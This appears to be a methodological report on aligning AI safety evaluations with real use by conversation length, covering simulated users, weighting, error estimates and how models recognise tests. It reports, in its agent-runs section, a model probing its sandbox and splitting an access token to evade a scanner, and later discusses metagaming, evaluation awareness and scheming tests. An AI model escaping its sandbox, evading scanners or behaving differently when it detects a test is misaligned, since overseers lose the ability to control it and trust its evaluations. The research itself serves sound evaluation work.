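With a script, every model receives the same user messages but writes its own side of the conversation. The scripted messages may then stop making sense. If one is "use the second recipe" and the model has offered only one recipe, the rest of the conversation may be useless. Gosai and colleagues decided against scripts for this reason.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, reduced the risk by writing messages that fit almost any reply, such as a request to make a text shorter. Their user asks for help with a message to a friend, a photo caption, dinner, a monthly budget and a weekend trip. Along the way, the user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign amounts to a crisis, but together they are worrying.

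The five cues came all at turn 21 in one condition and one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, in the other. A judge model rated the reply at turn 21 on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to dealing with it before the task. Two community mental health support workers had set the minimum acceptable response for each of nine scenarios, and where they disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard. The support workers expected almost the same response in both conditions.

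| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | Offered at least gentle support, cues together | Offered at least gentle support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
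| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

Both conditions have the same number of turns and nearly the same amount of user text, so conversation length can't explain the gap. Matching tests to production by turn count would not remove the gap. A 21-turn test with all the warning signs in the last message could still make GPT-5.5 look far safer than it would be with a user who reveals them gradually.

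The wording explains a small part of the gap. Peart and colleagues had lightly edited the combined cues to make them read naturally. When they repeated the experiment with the exact wording of the separate cues, the effect shrank somewhat for Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 but remained in all six models.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because only the reply at turn 21 counts. A model that urges the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and then just plans the weekend at turn 21 fails the test. This can't happen when the cues appear together, because the model has had no earlier chance to raise the subject.

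The researchers also checked whether the scripted conversations made sense. A language model read 30 complete conversations, with 750 user turns in total, and flagged 55 turns as odd. Peart reviewed these and judged none of them serious enough to affect the conversation. In one flagged turn, the user asked for help planning the trip as if nothing had happened, although the model had earlier declined to give that help because of a high-risk cue at turn 1. This shows that a careful script can stay coherent for 25 turns, at least when the user changes the task every five turns. A script in which the user works on one document throughout would be much harder to write, because each message would depend on what the model had written.

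A scripted user also can't answer the model's questions. If the model asks whether the user is safe, the script ignores the question and sends its next message, which is about pasta. A real user might have opened up or become annoyed, and either response could change what the model does later.

The study doesn't measure the effect of length itself, because it never presents the five cues at turn 1. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models recognised suicidal thoughts less reliably the later the statements appeared.

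### Simulated users

Only a simulated user both lets the tested model's mistakes accumulate and responds to them. But the conversation is realistic only if the simulator behaves like a person, and recent comparisons have found large differences between simulated and real users.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, remain polite and put up with the agent's errors. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of real people's.

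Such a user changes both the length and the structure of the conversation. Someone who states every requirement in the first message needs fewer turns, and the model avoids the losses that Laban and colleagues found when users reveal requirements gradually. A tester could tell the simulator to keep talking until the turn count matches production, but the extra turns would come after the model had all the requirements.

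Matching the number of turns may also leave the context length wrong. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated user of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. After 20 turns, the simulated user would have written 750 words and the real one 256, and longer questions may also lead to longer answers. With every simulator prompt tested, a classifier could still distinguish real from simulated sessions with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Only changing the simulator's weights closed the gap.

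A user simulator trained on real conversations can still be unrealistic in some settings. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on the user messages in WildChat, as more realistic than simulators that rely on instructions alone. But in the customer service comparison, UserLM-8b put nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details into each message as real people did. WildChat contains mostly general chat, which may be poor training for playing a shop's customer.

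A fixed correction for the simulator's bias won't work if the bias changes direction with task difficulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues with shopping tasks and participants from four countries. Agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Difficult tasks also tend to take more turns, so this bias could easily look like an effect of length when short and long simulated conversations are compared.

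*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective and cheap substitute for human evaluation. These findings are compatible if simulators help testers judge which assistant is better but still get the length and style of real messages wrong. Length and style also matter in a comparison with production.

A tester also can't validate a simulator just by finding its conversations plausible. If every simulated conversation lasts six turns, each may look natural, but the collection is still wrong if a quarter of real users leave after one turn. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that judging dialogues one at a time can miss differences between whole collections. It therefore compares simulated and real users on the same tasks, across about 1,000 dialogues in 16 domains.

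### Length in agent runs

An agent can work for hours after a single user message. Under the definition used so far, the whole run is one turn, whether the agent makes two tool calls or two thousand. Matching by turn count would therefore treat a short run and a very long one as equal in length.

A test that is shorter than real use can miss a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack but instead followed the task's public instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no violation.

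A long run can also make misbehaviour harder to recognise in any single step. When a scanner blocked one of the model's attempts because it contained an access token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. A grader that sees only one tool call may find nothing wrong, so a longer test needs a grader that reads the whole run.

OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect the distribution and length of real runs. It found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. A short test would miss this degradation.

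Even context length can be misleading, because compaction shortens it. Suppose an agent's software replaces the context with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens. By the time the run has added three million tokens, the software has done this 15 times, and the context may be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens long. An agent that has just started could have the same context length, but it would still have the user's original instruction word for word. For agent runs, testers therefore need to record the number of tool calls, the elapsed time, the total tokens and the number of compactions alongside the current context length.

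Replaying an agent's work is also difficult because the tools depend on files and services that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with the programming agent Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

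To test realism, they showed a judge model the shared prefix and two continuations, a real one by GPT-5.4 and a simulated one by GPT-5.5, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time without the additional resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where chance would be 50%.

This is a strong result for such a demanding setting, but it depends on how well the judge spots differences, and two runs can look equally real even if misbehaviour is more frequent in one. OpenAI checked the rates of misbehaviour separately by replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. The replayed rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

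Longer runs are harder to simulate because small errors add up. If 1 in 1,000 simulated tool results sends the agent in a direction it would not have taken in production, this affects about 1% of runs with 10 tool calls but 26% of runs with 300. The recorded run also becomes less useful to the simulator as the new model departs from it. A model that continues for an hour where its predecessor stopped will make many calls for which the original run contains no result.

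## Matching and weighting by turn count and context length

A developer who has already collected test and production logs can't make the test conversations longer, but can still compare replies written at similar points in a conversation. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit, normally a single reply at a known turn.
2. Record the turn index, context length, topic, available tools and system prompt for each reply.
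3. Sort the test and production replies into strata, which are groups that are alike in these variables.
4. Check that every stratum has enough replies from both sides.
5. Weight the test replies so that each stratum has the same share as in production.
6. Report the gap before and after weighting, with its uncertainty.

### What to record for each reply

A single reply has one turn index and one context length, while a conversation covers a range of both. Williams and colleagues also graded single replies. Grouping conversations by final length could bias the comparison because the model's replies help determine that length.

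Every variable should describe the situation just before the model replies, so context length includes the user's latest message but not the reply. Tools and system prompts matter because they can make a failure possible or impossible. For example, a model without a browser can't engage in calculator hacking at any turn.

Turn index and context length both need recording, since neither determines the other. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares WildChat with a collection of conversations between people. It requires the same minimum number of turns in both, but the two still differ greatly in length per turn. Gosai and colleagues call turn count a weak measure of how much history a model must process, because turn length is arbitrary. For their spoken conversations, they consider the total duration of the user's speech a more direct measure.

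Suppose an analyst compares test and production replies, using only those after turn 10. In both settings, the model fails in 2% of replies with less than 20,000 tokens of context and in 6% of replies with more. If 80% of the test replies but only 20% of the production replies have the shorter context, the overall failure rate is 2.8% in testing and 5.2% in production. Matching by turn alone leaves this gap of 2.4 percentage points, even though the model fails at the same rate in both settings within each context-length group.

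Matching by token count alone can be just as misleading. A 50,000-token context may be a contract uploaded in the first message or forty turns in which the user revealed the requirements one by one. Laban and colleagues found that spreading requirements across turns harms performance even when the context is short.

### Exact matching, strata and weights

Exact matching compares only replies with identical values of the matched variables. This is practical for system prompts and tools, which usually come in a few versions. It fails for context length, because hardly any test reply will have exactly as many tokens of context as a production reply.

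The analyst can use ranges instead, such as 1, 2–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50 turns. Narrow ranges make sense at the start because some of the largest changes occur between one turn and two. Five ranges for turns and five for tokens give 25 strata. Adding six topics and two sets of tools raises that to 300, so a thousand test replies would average about three per stratum.

Wider ranges put more replies in each stratum but allow larger differences in turn count within it. For example, the range above 50 turns could contain test replies at turn 55 and production replies at turn 300. An analyst can check whether these differences affect the result by splitting the widest strata and repeating the comparison.

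Weighting then corrects the shares of the strata. If a stratum holds 10% of the test replies and 60% of the production replies, each test reply in it receives a weight of 6. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to benchmark questions that a language model rewrote in different styles. Some questions had no usable rewrite, which changed the mix of difficulty. The correction sorts the original questions into ten groups by the models' average performance and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few typical environments where possible.

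When there are too many variables for strata, a statistical model can estimate the probability *e* that a reply with given features comes from production. Each test reply then receives the weight *e*/(1 − *e*). For example, if eight in ten replies with certain features come from production, each test reply with those features receives a weight of 4. The analyst still has to check that the weighted tests resemble production in both turns and tokens, since they may not if the model is poor.

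### Splitting the gap

Suppose a developer has the following figures, with only two strata to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Conversation so far | Share of test replies | Share of production replies | Test failure rate | Production failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 40% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long | 10% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.4% | 3.6% |

The raw gap is 2.2 points. To split it, let *w* be a stratum's share of replies and *r* its failure rate, with P for production and E for the tests. Then

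gap = Σ (*w*P − *w*E) × *r*E + Σ *w*P × (*r*P − *r*E).

The part due to the different mix of lengths is

(0.4 − 0.9) × 1% + (0.6 − 0.1) × 5% = 2.0 points,

and the remainder is

0.4 × (1.5% − 1%) + 0.6 × (5% − 5%) = 0.2 points.

Weighting gives the same result. With production's mix of lengths, the tests would have had a 3.4% failure rate, 0.2 points below production's.

About nine tenths of the gap between the totals would exist even if the model behaved the same in both settings at any given length, so a developer who saw only the totals could be misled into suspecting that the model behaves much better when it recognises a test. The small remainder is an average over two very different strata. In short conversations, the production rate is one and a half times the test rate, which may deserve investigation. In other data, large differences in opposite directions could cancel out across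 strata. The developer should therefore publish the figures for each stratum as well as the split.

The split is arithmetic and doesn't establish causes. Economists use the same method to study wage differences. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the two parts the composition effect and the structure effect, and discusses when they have a causal meaning. The 2.0 points could reflect harder requests in long conversations rather than length itself. The remaining 0.2 points could come from evaluation awareness, faulty test tools, or any other difference that the strata don't capture.

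Ozmen and Majumdar's advice to report results with and without equalised length applies here too, so readers should see both the 2.2-point and 0.2-point figures. They estimate that length accounted for 95.1% of their classifier's squared discriminability, a measure of how well it could separate successful attacks from failed ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on a simplified statistical model and attributes the whole drop in performance to removing length differences, although equalising length also changed which attacks remained in the sample.

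### The choice of reference

The formula above uses the tests' failure rates to calculate the effect of the length mix. It would be equally valid arithmetic to use the production rates:

gap = Σ (*w*P − *w*E) × *r*P + Σ *w*E × (*r*P − *r*E).

The length mix then accounts for 1.75 points and the remainder is 0.45 points. The two versions differ by 0.25 points because the gap between the settings is larger in short conversations, and production has fewer of those. Some analysts report this difference separately as an interaction, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does for changes in the labour market. In the example, the three parts would be 2.0, 0.45 and −0.25 points.

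The choice can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the shares and test rates stay the same, but the production failure rate is 3% in short conversations and 2% in long ones. The raw gap is now 1.0 point, and the two calculations give:

| Failure rates used for the length mix | Due to length mix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | +2.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Production | −0.5 points | +1.5 points |

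With the failure rates from the tests, longer conversations explain more than the whole gap, and the model appears to behave better in production than in the tests once length is equal, but with the production rates it appears to behave worse. The result reverses because failures rise with length in the tests and fall with length in production.

*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) found such reversals in real records of intensive care patients. The paper split the difference in death rates between men and women into parts in each of 139 subsets of the data. Switching the reference group from men to women changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Most of the reversals weren't statistically significant, but 2 with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN were significant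 at the 5% level. Better prediction models therefore don't solve the problem.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions and see no general reason to prefer one. The test rates are the natural choice for a developer who wants to know what the existing tests would have shown with production's mix of lengths, because the result is the weighted test score. If the two directions disagree in sign, no single number describes the gap well, and the developer should compare the strata one by one.

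### Conversations that no test reaches

The formula needs a test failure rate for every stratum that occurs in production. If some users reach turn 200 and no test goes beyond turn 30, there is no failure rate to weight for the turns after 30. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

Suppose 10% of production replies come after turn 100, and no tests cover those turns. The simplest solution is to leave those replies out and state that the comparison covers the other 90%. This is honest, but it excludes the replies the developer may most need to know about.

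Alternatively, the analyst can calculate how much the missing stratum could matter. Its test failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so it could add between 0 and 10 points to the weighted test rate. That range is too wide to be useful when the whole gap is 2.2 points. Assuming a rate between 5% and 10% narrows the contribution to between 0.5 and 1.0 point, but the result then depends on that assumption.

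A regression can also extrapolate the trend from earlier turns. This is risky because behaviour may change abruptly outside the tested range, as Grok 4 Fast's did beyond 50,000 tokens in the padding experiment. Running new tests at the missing lengths is better, and replaying production prefixes does this by design.

Thin overlap causes trouble too. Suppose the test rates in the worked example come from 1,000 replies, 900 short and 100 long. The standard error of the weighted failure rate is

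√(0.4² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 900 + 0.6² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 1.3 points,

compared with about 0.4 points for the unweighted rate. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 long replies, which now count for 60% of the result. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted test rate runs from about 0.8% to 6.0%. A remainder of 0.2 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the data would also be compatible with a remainder ten times as large.

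To reduce the margin of error to 0.2 points, the developer would need about 18,000 test replies in each stratum. Splitting the same 1,000 tests into 400 short and 600 long ones would also have reduced the standard error, to less than 0.6 points. Matching tests to production before running them is much more efficient than correcting the mix afterwards.

### Rare failures late in a conversation

Even production logs may contain too few late failures. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to detect it reliably, assuming the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 sampled replies. The threshold was 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies, or about 20 expected cases in the sample.

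The audit's threshold is higher than OpenAI's general limit of 1 in 200,000. Assuming again that 0.5% of replies come after turn 100, a behaviour that occurs only in those replies would have to appear in about 0.57% of them to reach the threshold.

Strata with no observed failures need special care. Williams and colleagues estimate rates as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures and *N* the number of replies, to avoid dividing by zero when they compare rates. The adjustment is negligible with 700,000 replies, but with 50 replies and no failures it produces a rate of almost 1%. An analyst who applied it to many small strata and added up the results would report failures that nobody had observed. It is safer to use the raw counts in the sum and merge small strata.

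Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. For conversation length, this could mean grading every reply after turn 100 but only one in a hundred of the earlier ones, and giving each graded early reply a hundred times the weight of a later one.

### When turns are not independent

The standard errors above assume that replies are independent, but replies in the same conversation share a user, a topic and a history. Suppose 5% of replies fail overall and the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.1. If one reply has failed, any other reply in that conversation has a 14.5% chance of failing.

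For *n* replies in conversations of *m* turns each, with correlation ρ, the number of independent replies that would provide the same precision is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

A set of 100 conversations with 50 turns each contains 5,000 replies, but because replies within a conversation are correlated, they provide only as much information as about 850 independent replies (5,000 / 5.9). At a failure rate of 5%, this raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.75 percentage points.

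Longer conversations add little information. With 100 conversations and a correlation of 0.1 between replies in the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent replies cannot exceed 1,000, however many turns each conversation has. A developer with a limited grading budget would learn about as much from one reply in each of 850 conversations as from all 5,000 replies in 100 conversations.

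Real logs contain conversations of unequal length, so analysts usually estimate the correlation's effect directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a clustered standard error:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different replies *i* and *j* in the same cluster (here, a conversation). If the scores in a conversation tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

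Miller calculated clustered standard errors for benchmarks with groups of related questions. For DROP, which asks multiple questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The correction can therefore be trivial or large enough to change the conclusion, so an analyst has to calculate it for the data at hand.

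A few very long conversations can account for most of the turns in a log. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses 47 donated conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, containing about 26,000 turns in total. The mean length is 564 turns, but the median is only 30. The study's conversation-level analysis has a sample size of 47.

Replies may also be correlated across conversations by the same user. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore suggests treating all questions and answers from one user as a cluster. This is difficult with public logs. WildChat, for example, identifies users only by an encoded internet address, which several people may share. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses associated with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations, but still interpret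 user-level results with caution.

According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), whether standard errors need to be clustered by conversation depends on how the sample was drawn. The ordinary standard error is appropriate if a developer estimates a month's failure rate from single replies drawn at random from all of that month's traffic, but it is too small if the developer first selects 100 conversations and then grades every reply in them.

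### The first failure

For some risks, a single failure matters more than the average rate. A user who receives instructions for self-harm at turn 12 isn't helped by 49 safe replies. In such cases, the developer can estimate the hazard, the probability that the first failure occurs at turn *t* given that none has occurred before:

*h*(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*),

where *T* is the turn of the first failure. The probability of getting through turn *t* without a failure is

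*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Calculating the hazard at each turn, which is the failure rate among conversations that reach that turn, accounts for users who leave early. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations fail at turn 1, 490 end there without failing, and 500 continue. If 10 of the 500 fail at turn 2, the hazards are 1% and 2%, so a user who stays for two turns has a 3.0% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.99 × 0.98). The share of all conversations with a failure is only 2.0%, because nearly half of the users left before the second turn.

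Calculating *S*(*t*) from observed counts in this way gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. It assumes that people who leave would have faced the same risk as those who stay. If users leave because the replies are getting worse, the estimate will be too high.

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one bad reply assumed that turns are independent. *TRACE* (2026) gives bounds that hold even if turns are correlated. The probability of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each turn, so at 0.1% per turn it is at most 6% over 60 turns. If the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, given none so far, is always at least *p*, then the probability of at least one in *t* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

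Several recent studies estimate how long language models go without a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to compare vision-language models before and after safety training. A failure is the first reply that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and observation stops after ten turns. The trained models went longer without a failure, both at this threshold and at the others tested.

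*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

They report that 17.6% of the agents gave in at some point, with an initial rate of 6.2%. If "initial" refers to the first step, as seems likely, the average hazard over the other 19 steps was only about 0.7%. A developer who assumed the initial rate at every step would have predicted that 72% of the agents would give in. Early on, the agents mainly cited craving, while later failures more often involved fatigue or a weighing of costs and benefits. Taking a reward isn't a safety failure, so these hazards are little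 evidence about misuse, but the method also applies to safety failures.

Bogdanov and colleagues modelled the hazard with the equation

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = α*ₜ* + β × *x*,

in which α*ₜ* is a separate baseline for each step and *x* describes the experimental condition. With conversation logs, *x* could include context length, topic and whether the conversation came from a test or from production. The coefficient for production would then compare the risk of a first failure at the same turn. It would still be subject to the survivor problem described earlier, since the conversations without a failure by turn 40 may differ between the two settings.

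*TAF-MED* (2026) deals with a similar problem in three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. It measures how often a model gives unsafe guidance at turn 2 or 3 after a safe first reply. The rate covers only conversations with a safe first reply, and the study reports their number alongside each rate because it differs between the eight models. The difference matters because a model that fails most difficult cases at turn 1 has mainly easy ones left.

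Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied how long nine models keep giving a correct answer. They used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then pushed back up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert or claiming that everyone disagrees. The models wrote 36,951 replies in total.

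A sudden change between one user message and the next was associated with a much higher risk of the model giving up the correct answer (hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o). Two conversations at turn 6 may therefore carry very different risks, which is another reason to record more than length.

Li and colleagues also report that the total change accumulated over a conversation protects against failure, which they attribute to adaptation. This conclusion is doubtful because the total grows with every turn a conversation survives, and some of their models predict the time of failure from a summary of the whole conversation. In those models, a high total could be the result of long survival rather than its cause. The paper also describes the conversations with the highest totals as those that failed soonest, which contradicts the claim.

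The accuracy figures are similarly suspicious. One model's prediction error falls to 0.000 at the eighth round, which would mean perfect forecasts at the point furthest from the start. Either information about the conversation's length leaked into the predictors, or the scoring treats the last round unusually. An analyst can avoid such a leak by predicting whether each turn fails only from what was in the log before the model replied.

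## How length affects whether a model recognises a test

Matching by length is simplest if length only affects how well a model behaves. If length also affects whether the model recognises a test, then the model may behave worse in a longer test because the context is long, and may also behave differently because the test has become easier or harder to recognise. To check for this second effect, researchers need to measure recognition. They do this in three ways, and length can distort each of them.

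### Asking a model to classify a transcript

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, where 0.5 is chance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92 as the upper bound for humans.

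Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

Whether a model classifies a transcript as a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two work-related benchmarks, it classified at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it classified more than 89% as tests. They therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. Asking can also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it stays the same if asking raises them all equally, but changes if asking mainly affects ambiguous transcripts. Li and colleagues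 treat the result as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

The method has a further weakness when used to study length. The classifying model reads the finished transcript, whereas a model replying at turn 3 has seen only three turns. The classifier can therefore recognise the test from a clue at turn 12, which can't have influenced the reply at turn 3.

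Length may also explain part of the AUROC. Li and colleagues' tests lean towards short questions and answers, while their real transcripts include many coding sessions. Agent work makes up 24% of the tests and 44% of the real transcripts. One of their questions is whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally, for example through "reactive follow-ups". A one-turn conversation can't contain follow-ups, and the selection procedure chose this question for four of six models.

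### Reading the model's reasoning

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge model grades both the reasoning and the answer on a scale from no awareness to an explicit statement that awareness changed the answer. Careful reasoning alone doesn't count as awareness. The paper calls its rates lower bounds. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, although their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware.

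OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the broader category of "metagaming". This is reasoning about scoring, rewards or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. It increased even where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning was not the main cause.

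A fall in the rate of metagaming is hard to interpret. In one test, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples late in training to 2.7% in the released model. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for better reasons or just stopped writing its metagaming down. The model had also started to use unusual words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for the people or systems judging it, which a simple keyword search would miss.

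Longer runs can also raise the share of runs that mention a test simply by giving the model more chances to do so, just as longer conversations are more likely to contain at least one bad reply. If each reasoning passage has an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, an agent run with 100 passages has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one mention. Counting mentions per passage or per thousand tokens avoids this error.

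### Reading activations

The third method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the input is a test. Outside researchers can't use this method on closed models because they don't have access to the activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes the probe's direction by subtracting the average activations in deployment contexts from those in test contexts. To check that the probes had learned something meaningful, the researchers compared them with classifiers that relied on simple features such as prompt length.

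Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the strength of the evaluation-awareness signal follows a power law in model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that, in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best place to read the signal moves from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones. A probe fixed at one layer could therefore miss the signal.

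A probe can also detect the wrong thing. Devbunova trained one on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from the first messages of real chats. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so she selected chat messages to match the questions' length distribution. She then applied the probe to real requests rewritten as exam questions and to opening lines from a conversational benchmark. She trained a second probe on all four groups.

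| Prompts | Classified as tests by the first probe | Classified as tests by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected exam format. Length can't explain its success, because its two training groups had matching lengths. The second probe looks much better, but Devbunova did not match the conversational benchmark for length, and its prompts are shorter, so the probe may have relied on length or some other peculiarity of the dataset. All the prompts were single messages, so the experiment provides no evidence about turn count.

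### What gave the tests away to GPT-5.2

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.2 from two of these methods, asking the model and reading its reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in production, in replays of its own production conversations, and in traditional tests. Separate copies of the model then classified each complete transcript, and monitors searched the reasoning for metagaming and statements about being in an alignment test. The tests covered scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer doesn't want), reward hacking (satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task properly), and capability.

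| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed production | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
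| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Replays resembled production on all three measures, while the classifier recognised almost every traditional test. Rates of spoken awareness vary much more. The 26.80% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one set, in which the model is asked to sabotage a safety evaluation. This set supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the 15 scheming sets, the monitor found no spoken awareness, although the classifier recognised at least 99% of the transcripts in each as tests.

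Judging by its reasoning, the classifier relied mainly on format cues, such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues also don't break the rates down by turn count or context length, so the large contrast between tests and production doesn't show that length made the tests recognisable.

Only 5.38% of production transcripts were classified as tests, which limits how much a short context can matter by itself. Williams and colleagues sampled production by turn. If ChatGPT conversations averaged 2.5 turns, as in the first release of WildChat, about 40% of the sampled turns would be first turns. Even if every transcript classified as a test were one of these, the classifier would have flagged only about 13% of first turns (5.38 / 40). With ShareChat's average of 5.3 turns for ChatGPT, the limit would be about 28%. Most one-turn conversations therefore don't look like tests to GPT-5.2.

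A long context doesn't keep a test from being recognised either. SWE-Bench tasks involve many files and tool results, yet the classifier recognised all of them as tests. It also recognised all 299 samples of a scheming test called "Long-document verification", although the monitors detected neither spoken awareness nor metagaming in any of them.

### The case that short prompts look like tests

Length could still matter in combination with other cues. Bayes' rule shows how an ideal reader would combine them. For each feature of a conversation, the reader updates the odds that it is a test:

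new odds = old odds × (frequency of the feature in tests / frequency in production).

Suppose 1% of conversations are tests, so the odds start at 1 to 99. As in the earlier worked example, 90% of tests but only 40% of production conversations are short. A short conversation then multiplies the odds by 2.25 (90 / 40), and a long one divides them by 6 (60 / 10). If the other cues are independent of length, the reader would arrive at these probabilities:

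| Other cue | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.2% |
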